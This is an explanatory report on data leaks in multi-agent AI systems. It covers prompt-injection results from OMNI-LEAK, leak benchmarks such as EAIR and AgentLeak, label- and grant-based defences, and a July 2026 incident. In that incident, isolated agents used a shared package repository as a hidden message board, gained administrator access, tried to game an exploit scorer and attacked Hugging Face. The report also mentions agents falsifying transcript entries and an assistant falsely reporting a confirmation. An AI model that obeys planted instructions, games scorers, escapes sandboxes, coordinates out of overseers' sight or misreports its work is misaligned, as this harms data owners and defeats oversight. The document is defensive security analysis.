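A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. If the email agent sent them to a different address, the run counted as a failure, so the results may understate how often the data left the system. All five questions concern department names, the field that contained the planted text, so the results describe what happens when a user's question leads the agent to that field. They do not measure how often users would ask such a question in ordinary work.

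### Results by model and database size

Naik and colleagues report the expected number of user questions per leak, which is the number of runs divided by the number of leaks, rounded up. A lower figure means a more vulnerable model. The table's last column converts these figures into the approximate share of all 3,000 runs that leaked data.

| Model | Explicit version: small / medium / large database | Implicit version: small / medium / large database | Share of runs that leaked |
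|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6 / 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 / 9 | 16–20% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 17 / 17 / 9 | 18 / 20 / 14 | about 7% |
| gpt-4.1 | 23 / 17 / 18 | 42 / 34 / 56 | about 4% |
| o4-mini | 500 / no leak / no leak | no leak in any | 1 run |
| claude-sonnet-4 | no leak in any | no leak in any | 0 |

Every model except claude-sonnet-4 fell to at least one attack, but the differences among the other four are large. The smallest, gpt-4.1-mini, leaked in about one run in six, while o4-mini leaked once in 3,000. (The paper gives conflicting values for two cells. Another of its tables has 13 instead of 9 for gpt-4.1-mini, and another has 33 instead of 17 for gemini-2.5-flash. Neither changes the order of the models.)

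Database size had no consistent effect on the number of leaks. The paper suggests that large production databases may therefore also be at risk, which is plausible, but the largest database tested had only 100 rows per table. Size did affect the damage from each leak, because a successful attack took every Social Security number in the table, whether there were five, 20 or 100.

The planted text also made the models' answers less accurate. Without an attack, they answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly. Under attack, gpt-4.1's accuracy fell to about 62% on the large database, and o4-mini's fell to about 76% in the implicit version, where it leaked nothing. Users who get odd replies to simple questions might report them, so a company could discover the planted text before it causes a leak. Accuracy fell most on the larger databases, so the attack may be easier to notice there.

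### Adding agents and mixing models

To see how the number of agents affects the attack, the team ran similar attacks on three other arrangements. One had only the database agent, one added an orchestrator, and the largest also had the email agent and two more agents for reports and calendars. The first two could not send email, so the attack texts instead told the database agent to copy the private data into the public database table, where the attacker could read it. The table shows the expected number of questions per leak for the medium database, with the explicit version first and the implicit version second.

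| Model | Database agent alone | Orchestrator and database agent | With email agent | With email, report and calendar agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6 / 25 | 4 / 10 | 4 / 7 | 4 / 6 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 3 / 30 | 3 / 41 | 17 / 20 | 20 / 42 |
| gpt-4.1 | 10 / 250 | 8 / 46 | 17 / 34 | 18 / 28 |
| o4-mini | 84 / 250 | 59 / 500 | no leak / no leak | no leak / no leak |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 10 / no leak | 9 / 450 | no leak / no leak | no leak / no leak |

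Claude-sonnet-4 therefore avoided leaks completely only in the e-mail tests. When the explicit text told it to copy the numbers into the public table, it did so in about one run in ten. In the logs of the e-mail tests, it often described the planted text as malicious and ignored it. In one log from the public-table tests, it treated a nearly identical text as a message about a blocked operation and tried to work around the block. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training may have covered phishing attempts with suspicious e-mail addresses.

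Adding agents had no consistent effect. With the implicit text, gpt-4.1 leaked more often as the system grew, but with the explicit text it leaked less often once the attack had to pass through the email agent. The goal also changed between the second and third arrangements, so the effect of adding an agent is hard to separate from the effect of changing the task. Still, testing one agent is a poor guide to the system that contains it. For gpt-4.1 on the medium database, the implicit text needed 250 questions with the database agent alone and 34 with all three agents.

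The same figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that hiding the structure of the database offers little protection. Hiding it made little difference for gpt-4.1-mini with three agents, but raised the number of questions per leak from 10 to 250 for a lone database agent running gpt-4.1.

A further experiment combined the strongest and weakest models. When gpt-4.1-mini ran the orchestrator and claude-sonnet-4 ran the other agents, the implicit attacks never succeeded, and the explicit ones rarely did. When the models were swapped, the implicit attacks needed only six to nine questions, about as few as when gpt-4.1-mini ran everything. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the message that reached the orchestrator no longer looked like an attack.

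The paper's main recommendation is to place a monitor or filter at every exchange between agents and to alert a human when it finds something suspicious. Given this result, the filter has to check the text before an agent rewrites it. The paper also recommends checking what people may enter into the database, which happens at that earlier stage.

### The five-day estimate

Naik and colleagues warn that a low success rate can be misleading. They estimate that at a rate of 1 in 500, a 100-person company could suffer a leak within five days. The paper doesn't state the assumptions, but the arithmetic works if each person asks one question a day:

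100 people × 1 question × 5 days = 500 questions

At 1 in 500, this gives an average of one leak over five days. The chance of at least one leak is about 63% rather than 100%, because some five-day periods would have none and others more than one.

For the estimate to hold, every question must also lead the database agent to the planted text, and everyone who asks must have access to the private table. The text must stay in place for all five days, and each question must have the same independent chance of causing a leak. The condition about access is the least realistic, since a company that restricts a table usually gives access to only a small part of its staff. If ten of the 100 people had access and a quarter of their questions led the agent to the planted text, it would take 200 days to reach 500 relevant questions.

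The rate is uncertain because it matches a result based on a single leak, which occurred in o4-mini's 500 runs with the explicit text on the small database. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Across all 3,000 of its runs, o4-mini leaked data only once, and at that rate the five days would become 30.

The weaker models remain at risk even under assumptions much less favourable to the attacker. The paper says that they could leak data within minutes. With 100 relevant questions spread over an eight-hour day, gpt-4.1-mini's first leak would be expected after six or seven questions, or about half an hour. Even with the 2.5 relevant questions a day from the example above, it would take less than three days. An attacker also loses little by waiting, because there is nothing more to do once the text is in the table.

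### Tests on newer models

Developers have since released newer models, and the closest thing to a repeat of the test gives mixed results. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) at Oracle rebuilt the test with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, using 1,000 attack cases and 500 harmless ones. They scored each attack by how much data it exposed, from 0% (none) to 100% (a complete leak), so their figures are not success rates and can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

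Without added defences, GPT-5.6-Terra and Muse-Glimmer-30B each had a mean exposure of 0.1%, and Grok-4.3 had 16.3%. The first two models may be better at ignoring planted instructions, but the new attack texts may also have been weaker. Naik and colleagues withheld their texts from the public version of the paper, and the Oracle team did not run the 2025 models on its own texts, so it is unclear which explanation applies.

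A simple defence that repeats the user's task in the prompt reduced Grok-4.3's exposure to 0.4%. MAS-Guard, in which a separate model inspects tool calls and the messages between agents, reduced it to 0.1%. Monitoring can therefore work well in such a system, at least against attacks not designed to evade the monitor. FIDES, a defence based on information-flow control, reduced exposure to 0.0% for all three models, but for two of them the share of harmless tasks completed fell below the threshold Kachuee and colleagues set.

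Other tests suggest that newer models still have the underlying weakness. In one set of tasks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which includes legal filings, planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 58% to 59% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 10% to 13%. One of the most effective attacks swapped the recipient of an e-mail, which is also the last step of OMNI-LEAK, and succeeded against GPT-5.2 in up to 88% of cases. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections passed between agents in a six-agent system succeeded 31% of the time, and those that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time.

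### Analysis: the leak in terms of labels

Naik and colleagues did not test category labels. The analysis here applies the rules of category labels to their system and is not an experimental result.

Suppose the private table has the label {payroll} and the public table has the empty label { }. When a privileged user makes a request, all three agents have the label {payroll}. An outside e-mail address has the label { } because the company does not control who reads mail sent there. The next table compares the Bell-LaPadula rules with rules that use the inclusion test for both reading and writing, as SELinux does for files.

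| Step | Subject's label | Label of object or recipient | Inclusion test | Bell-LaPadula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes to the public table | { } | { } | Allowed | Allowed |
| Database agent reads the public table | {payroll} | { } | Allowed | Allowed |
| Database agent reads the private table | {payroll} | {payroll} | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agents pass the numbers to one another | {payroll} | {payroll} | Allowed | Allowed |
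| Email agent sends the numbers outside | {payroll} | { } | Allowed | Refused |
| Variant: database agent copies the numbers to the public table | {payroll} | { } | Allowed | Refused |

Both sets of rules permit every read. The system already limited the database agent to the requesting user's access, but this did not help because the user was privileged. As with Hardy's compiler, the authority came from one party and the instruction from another. The access check established that the user could see Social Security numbers, but it could not determine whether the user had asked for them.

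The Bell-LaPadula write rule stops the leak at the last step. The message has the label {payroll}, the outside address has the empty label { }, and {payroll} is not a subset of { }. The email tool would refuse to send the message, regardless of the attacker's pretext or how the agents had reworded the instruction or the numbers. A message to a colleague in the payroll department would still go through if the company had given that colleague's address the label {payroll}.

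For this to work, the label has to reach the email tool. In the system that Naik and colleagues built, the tool receives a subject, an address and a body of text, none of which records the table the text came from. If the software labelled the database query's result {payroll} but dropped the label when the database agent wrote its answer, the tool would receive unlabelled text. Software outside the models therefore has to carry the label through two messages between agents, even if the text is reworded on the way.

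A check on the email tool alone would also miss writes to the public table, which is how the data left in the arrangements without an email agent. Claude-sonnet-4 was much more vulnerable in those arrangements than in the email tests. The same rule has to cover every tool that can write to a place with fewer categories, including the database.

Labels can also be used at an earlier step. All five test questions needed only the public table. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a privileged user could ask about departments in a session with the label { }. The database agent would still read the planted instruction, but it could not open the private table.

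Something other than the agents that read the data would have to choose the session's label before they read anything. If the orchestrator could raise the label later, it could do so by following the planted text. A lower label also doesn't protect a task that needs the private table. Someone who asks for a summary of payroll records must work with the label {payroll}, and the write rule is then the only one of these measures that stops the agents from sending the records out if they follow the planted text.

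The write rule can block harmless mail from privileged users' agents. If the label belongs to the session, their agents cannot send mail to an outside address while the label is {payroll}, even to confirm a meeting. If the label belongs to the data, the agents can send outside mail until they read from the private table. An attacker could exploit this restriction too, by planting an instruction that only tells the agent to read the private table. The numbers would stay inside the company, but the user could not send outside mail for the rest of the session.

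## EAIR and AgentLeak: what agents disclose in messages to one another

The OMNI-LEAK attack depended on a planted instruction, but agents also disclose restricted data when nobody attacks them. One agent asks an ordinary question, and another includes information in its answer that the first agent's user isn't allowed to see. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how often this happens. The main remedy restricts the answering agent to data that both it and the requester are allowed to access, which stops some of these leaks but not all.

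### EAIR: an ordinary question to a privileged agent

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built small simulated workplaces to study failures that arise between agents. One workplace tests a version of the confused deputy, using an assistant that can only look things up in a public directory and a specialist that can read full records.

1. An employee sends the assistant a question about work, such as a project's budget for the next quarter. The question never asks for private data.
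2. The assistant cannot reach the record itself, so it passes the question to the specialist.
3. The specialist reads the full record and replies in free text.
4. The assistant writes an answer for the employee.

The test has nine task instances, with three harmless phrasings in each of three domains (HR, finance and security). Each record has four restricted fields, such as a colleague's pay and performance rating in HR. The fields contain unique marker strings, so searching the assistant's answer for those strings shows whether it includes the fields' exact contents. A judge model also checks each answer for paraphrases.

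In one finance run, an employee called Alex asked about a project's budget. Alex had permission to see six fields, including the project's owner and its public budget status. The specialist returned four more, among them a vendor's sealed bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed them on.

The simulation has six settings. The first three in the table concern access control.

| Setting | Value in all 90 runs | Alternative |
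|---|---|---|
| Requester's identity and permissions | Do not travel with the request | Travel with the request |
| How the specialist's instructions describe the assistant | Trusted colleague | Untrusted client |
| Field-level access list in the specialist's tool | Off | On |
| Specialist's goal | A complete answer | Only what the requester needs to know |
| Relevance of the restricted fields to the question | High | Low |
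| Channel for asking about the requester's permissions | On | Off |

The main experiment did not vary the settings, so it gives one overall leak rate and cannot show how much each setting contributes. The settings also depend on one another. With the access list on, the tool refuses any request without a verified requester, so the list alone would block the specialist's work instead of narrowing its answer.

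### What the specialists disclosed

Ma and colleagues ran ten models nine times each, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (78%). DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 397B and Mistral Large 3 leaked in all nine of their runs, while GPT-5.5 leaked in three and Llama 3.3 70B in one. Llama's low figure may not reflect caution. In one of its HR runs, the specialist returned a garbled fragment, and the assistant falsely told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team.

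The models withheld some fields. No HR answer revealed pay, but 21 of 30 revealed performance ratings, and 27 of 30 security answers revealed the status of an incident. The models apparently treated pay as sensitive in general rather than checking what the particular employee was allowed to see.

The assistant added almost no protection. Specialists disclosed restricted data to it in 73 runs, and it passed the data on in 70 of those. The three exceptions all came from one model in one domain.

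Specialists could have used the inquiry channel to check the employee's permissions, because the system replied to any question sent there with the requester's verified identity and permitted fields. They used the channel in only six runs, always after reading the record, and asked only about business matters such as which fiscal year applied. None used the permissions in the reply to limit its answer. This part of the test was somewhat unfair to the models, because the tool's description mentioned only sending a question to the other agent, not that the reply could include permissions.

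Exact matching of the marker strings found only 32 of the 70 leaks. The rest were paraphrases, such as "credential rotation" for part of a security containment plan, which a filter that searches messages for known strings would miss. A list of telltale phrases found 64 of the 70, but someone has to write such a list for each field in advance.

### Sending the requester's permissions with the question

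Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow by requiring each request to name the original requester, the record and the fields the requester may see. Trusted software takes the identity from the session and the list of fields from the access policy, and it rejects incomplete requests before the specialist runs. An assistant cannot get around this check by writing a name and permissions into the question.

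No restricted field reached the employee in 20 new runs, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 16%. All 20 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the first test, so there is no earlier leak rate for it. The specialist can still read the whole record, and only its instructions limit it to the permitted fields.

All 20 runs passed the usefulness test, which required only that the final answer contain at least one relevant keyword. In one finance run, the software rejected three requests to the specialist as incomplete. The assistant then answered from the public directory that the budget allocation was pending and suggested that the employee confirm it. The specialist contributed nothing to this answer, though it was safe and perhaps the best available to someone with Alex's permissions.

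### AgentLeak: messages compared with final outputs

In EAIR, the agent with more access reveals too much in its reply. An agent can also reveal too much when it delegates work. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that gave its user an appointment confirmation with no sensitive information but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent for verification.

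AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, but the task needs only three of them. Two domain experts judged which fields were necessary, and any other field that appears in a channel counts as a leak.

The software records seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, inputs to tools, outputs from tools, shared memory, logs and stored files. The main experiment measured final outputs, messages and shared memory. It ran each scenario on five models, both with a single agent and with a coordinator plus a worker, and produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

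With two agents, private data leaked through messages in 68.8% of runs, through shared memory in 46.7% and through final outputs in 27.2%. A single agent leaked data through its final output in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work therefore reduced leaks through final outputs, but it increased the share of runs with a leak in any of the three channels to 68.9%.

The table gives the results for two agents. Its last column divides the runs that leaked only internally by all runs that leaked.

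| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages | Clean output but internal leak | Share of leaking runs that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| All models | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% | 61% |

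A check of final outputs misses a leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about 61% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as a share of violations, but the total includes runs without any leak. The check misses the largest share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the cleanest outputs, so a good result on final outputs is weak evidence of what the agents tell each other.

Attacks explain very little of this. Half the scenarios contained no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. (A separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks found rates of only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but its own breakdown contradicts this.)

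AgentLeak counts unnecessary sharing between two agents in the same system as a leak, even if the data stay inside the company, on the principle that each agent should receive only what its task requires. EAIR's 78% is stronger evidence of an access violation because the data reached a person without permission to see them. AgentLeak's five models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less. EAIR gives some reason to doubt this, since more recent models such as GPT-5.6 Terra leaked in six of nine runs there.

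### Filtering messages as well as outputs

Defences that act only on a system's final output don't affect the messages between its agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested defences on a selected set of scenarios without attacks. An output filter reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left leaks in internal messages at 31%. Instructions to protect privacy reduced output leaks to 19% and internal leaks only to 29%.

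They then built a filter for messages and shared memory that masks every field not permitted in that channel. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data the filter had masked.

The filter had a list of the fields each scenario's task required, which a company would not usually have. Category labels would need similar detail to do the same job. If a patient's name and diagnosis both carry the category "medical", a worker cleared for that category may receive both, even if it needs only the name to book an appointment.

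### The intersection rule

The EAIR leak occurs because the specialist uses its own access to answer someone else's question. With category labels, the main remedy is the rule that IPC Inspection applies to Android permissions: for that request, the delegate keeps only the categories that both parties hold. Let r be the requester and d the delegate. The effective label is

E = C(r) ∩ C(d)

When the travel agent asks something of the coordinator, E is again {travel}. The system uses E in place of the delegate's own label in the inclusion test. An object's categories all lie in the intersection only if they all lie in both labels:

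C(o) ⊆ E if and only if C(o) ⊆ C(r) and C(o) ⊆ C(d)

For a chain of agents from p₀ to pₙ, the effective label is C(p₀) ∩ C(p₁) ∩ … ∩ C(pₙ), so a request can open a file only if each agent in the chain could have opened it alone. Each step can remove categories but never add any, so an agent gains no access by routing a request through agents with more categories.

In the EAIR example, suppose Alex has the label { }, the specialist has {finance}, and each restricted field carries the category "finance". The effective label is { }, so the specialist can read the six public fields but not the sealed bid. This is safer than the repair Ma and colleagues tested, because the bid never enters the specialist's trajectory, so the model cannot paraphrase it. As with IPC Inspection, the limit does not protect the bid if the specialist has already read the record, for example in an earlier task that it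 remembers.

The company also has to decide whether agents that relay a request count as parties. EAIR's assistant can see only public data, so its label is { }. If it counts, even a finance manager who asks through it will get only public data. If only the original requester counts, as in the EAIR repair, the manager gets an answer, but the restricted data pass through an assistant that isn't allowed to see them. Running the assistant in a fresh session with the manager's label avoids both problems.

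### Leaks that the rule stops and leaks that it permits

The next table applies the rule to three situations. It is an analysis of the rule and not an experimental result.

| Situation | Requester | Delegate | Who receives the data | Effective label | Does the rule stop the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's question reaches a specialist, as in EAIR | { } | {finance} | Employee { } | { } | Yes |
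| Payroll clerk's agents follow a planted instruction, as in OMNI-LEAK | {payroll} | {payroll} | Outside address { } | {payroll} | No |
| Coordinator working for a payroll clerk sends too much to the travel agent, as in AgentLeak | {payroll} | {payroll, travel} | Travel agent {travel} | {payroll} | No |

The rule stops a requester with little access from borrowing more. It fails when the requester is entitled to the data but the recipient is not, because the intersection leaves out the recipient. In the OMNI-LEAK case, the rule therefore allows the read and doesn't limit where the agents send the figures.

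If the system has the full list of recipients before the agents read anything, it can include the recipients' labels in the intersection. For a message to an outside address, the intersection is {payroll} ∩ {payroll} ∩ { } = { }, so the agents cannot open the salary table. But the planted instruction in OMNI-LEAK supplied the outside address only after the task had begun. In that case, the system must either refuse new recipients or check each one against what the agents have already read.

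Like IPC Inspection, the rule can block harmless work. Even a yes-or-no answer about whether a project can afford another contractor may depend on a restricted budget figure, so someone with the authority to declassify the answer would have to approve it.

### Bounded Agents: forbidden combinations of actions

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines an intersection rule with limits on which actions an agent may take in the same session. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the pairs of actions it may not combine (X). When one agent delegates to another, software outside the models combines their scopes:

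S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, while prohibitions accumulate. The third part works like the effective label above. The fourth covers the case that the intersection misses. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to send external e-mail, but the system can forbid it to do both in one session.

In the tests, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The results therefore measure the protection around the model, not the model's ability to recognise an attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the system cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four domains. It also blocked all 544 data-theft cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

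These benchmarks attack single agents, so they provide more evidence about the forbidden combinations than about delegation. For delegation, Muruaga proved that the resources an agent can affect never increase from one step of the chain to the next, and tested the software on 99 chains of two to eight steps. The added protection also reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another, across 949 AgentDojo pairs of a task and an attack.

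The guarantee against dangerous combinations of actions holds only if someone has listed them all. It also depends on how finely the company divides its action types. If "read" covers both salary records and office notices, forbidding "read" together with "send outside e-mail" also stops an agent that has read only a notice from sending outside e-mail. The rule applies only within a single session, and Muruaga assumes that the attacker cannot operate across sessions. An agent with persistent memory could read a salary in one session and send it in the next.

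### DelegateGuard: permitted recipients

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lists recipients in advance. A user's task begins with a grant that specifies the task's purpose, the data labels and operations allowed, where the data may go and how many times agents may delegate further. An agent can pass on part of its grant but cannot add to it. Software outside the model checks every action, and if the user cancels the task, all grants derived from it stop working.

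For example, an orchestrator that summarises a confidential contract may give a formatting agent permission to send text to the user. If an attacker has planted a clause in the contract instructing the agent to send the text to an outside web address, the software blocks the transfer because the permission does not cover that address. The same check would stop the last step of OMNI-LEAK.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office workflows with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacks that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine (20%), and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks with it in place. In a separate scripted test, a plain list of permitted destinations had the same 20% leak rate. In ten further cases, an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, and the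 plain list blocked none.

The protection depends on the first grant of permissions being correct. In testing, adding a single outside web address to it for convenience allowed 30 of 45 scripted attacks to succeed. Grants that were too narrow, such as one that left out the permission to send, blocked all the harmless tasks. Since an agent can pass on only the permissions it has, the orchestrator also needs every permission that any of its delegates will use, which makes it the most valuable agent for an attacker to control.

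All nine remaining leaks came from the code-review workflow, where every attack succeeded. Its agents handle details of an unpublished security flaw, and their legitimate task is to post a review comment that outsiders can read. The grant therefore allows them to send data with this label to a public place. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can prevent such a leak if it ignores the content of the message, because a harmless comment and one that reveals the flaw have the same sender, purpose, label and destination.

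A strict write rule would prevent the leak by blocking anything with the flaw's label from public pages, but it would also stop the agents from posting their review. A content filter that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks in the scripted workflows, but the agents then completed only 20% of their harmless tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the grants with content checks and explicit declassification for public destinations.

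## The OpenAI agents of July 2026: separate sandboxes with one shared service

Filters, grants and intersection rules act on messages that a system's designers expect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through an internal package repository, a service from which they installed software. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes could reach the repository. About 700 of the agents went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

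### What OpenAI separated and what it shared

A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that runs a model's commands. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with a command line, Python and a package installer. The containers got software from internal mirrors and were not supposed to contact public package sites. One of the mirrors was Artifactory, a repository program from JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

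Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI lets some agents delegate work to one another through a special tool, but it intends agents to stay isolated in most training and evaluation settings.

Two outside organisations, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (which studies AI safety), examined how the isolation failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that Artifactory's design does not keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see which packages other agents were installing even before any of them tried to communicate. The minimal permission an agent needed to install packages also let it leave messages.

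The agents sent each other messages using ordinary permissions that worked as OpenAI had set them, but they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The attack on Hugging Face depended on both the messages and the internet access.

### How the channel returned after a rebuild

OpenAI dates the earliest of these messages to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using a login that OpenAI had given them all for installing packages. One internal team noticed the activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

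Heavy use by agents brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI then withdrew the shared login from new workloads, restricted the requests that agents could make and switched to a fresh installation, which erased the messages. The people leading the response did not yet know about the message board, so they intended these changes to address a break-in and an outage, not to close a channel between agents.

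Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 UTC, and OpenAI's log shows the first message in the rebuilt repository at 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later. OpenAI had closed the known route to administrator access, but agents could still write to a place that other agents could read, and this time they did not need a login. Training may also have contributed, since OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board existed.

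### The scale of the communication

Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the whole period, about 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, and about 19,000 asked questions or made requests.

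OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, only 6% used the board, but a few hundred were enough for a large attack. On 11 July, as the attack grew, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it.

Agents with unsolvable tasks were especially likely to find the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many of the agents were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Some went on to run code on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data, using login details that its users had exposed online and flaws in the company's systems.

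One agent found working logins for Hugging Face and posted them on the board, where hundreds of agents could use them. Agents in other sandboxes then did so. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

### The investigators' access and the gaps in their data

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

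The investigators could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, and they had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

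Accounts of the period they covered differ slightly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all their data date from 7 July or later.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found no case in which the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. These limitations weaken their account of the agents' reasoning more than their count of messages, which is based on the contents of the repository.

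The records also have gaps:

- OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The investigators' understanding is consistent with this, but they did not check it carefully.
- Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, which the board's records do not cover.
- The transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, judging by a random sample of 100 messages that the investigators tried to trace.
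- About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

The figure of 70,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### What OpenAI's report adds

OpenAI also reports that the agents used the shared repository to communicate, but its account covers a longer period and more of the infrastructure than that of the investigators, whose main data came from one area of the service. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories within Artifactory that agents had used for messages, so closing only the best-known board would have left many others open.

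The day before, agents from a different internal model in a separate evaluation had found keys that earlier agents left in a part of the repository open to anyone, and had used them to regain administrator access. The repository therefore also let material from one run reach agents in later runs, even after the first run had ended.

OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. Neither report independently confirms the other in full, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

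### Analysis: how one shared object joins compartments

This is an analysis, because neither investigation tested category labels.

If each agent has its own category, so that agent i has the label {aᵢ}, no agent can open another's files. The Bell-LaPadula rules let a subject both read and write an object only if their labels match, so agents that all read and write one shared object would all need the same label. Such an object therefore puts them all in one compartment, whatever labels their sandboxes have. With 1,200 agents, one such object connects 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs.

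The shared parts of the repository were open to every agent, like SELinux files with the empty label. The Bell-LaPadula write rule would have blocked the messages, because {aᵢ} is not a subset of { }. But it would also have blocked some ordinary installations. When an agent requests a package that the repository does not yet hold, the repository downloads it and keeps a copy that others can see. Installing such a package is therefore a write as well as a read, although an administrator might class it only as a read.

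Artifactory had an internet connection that the sandboxes lacked, and agents got it to use that connection for them, which is a confused deputy problem. Artifactory could not have reliably enforced labels itself, because agents gained administrator access to it in June and again in July, so something outside it has to enforce the separation.

### Three designs for a package service

Each label gets its own repository with its own storage, so an agent can write only where agents with the same label can read. This separates agents only if their labels differ. All of the roughly 1,200 agents were taking ExploitGym, so a single repository for ExploitGym would have left them together. To keep every agent apart, OpenAI would have needed one repository per agent.

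If each of 20,000 agents had its own repository with 10 gigabytes of packages, the copies would take up 200 terabytes, and OpenAI would have to start, update and delete 20,000 repositories. It could save space by having all the repositories use a common store, but if agents' requests could change that store, it would again be an object the agents share. The repositories would also all run the same software with the same flaws, and an agent that used one of these flaws to reach the internet could still exchange messages with other agents on an outside site.

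With a **read-only shared copy**, staff choose the packages in advance, and every agent reads from the same fixed collection. The collection has the empty label, so all agents may read it, but none may write to it. This prevents agents from leaving messages in the repository. The service also needs no internet connection, because it never has to download anything during a run.

Agents can use only what the copy includes, so staff must predict what each task requires and prepare a new copy when packages change, including when a security fix comes out. A missing file can make a task impossible, which was the situation when an agent left the first note in May. The copy has to be read-only in every respect that agents can observe. If it displays download counts or recent requests, agents can still affect what others see. They might also signal to each other through the load on the server, which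 is a covert channel.

A **broker** is a separate program that stands between the agents and the repository. An agent gives it the name and version of a package, and the broker checks the request, fetches the package and returns only that. The agent cannot browse the repository, store anything in it or see what other agents have requested. Unlike a fixed copy, a broker can supply new packages during a run.

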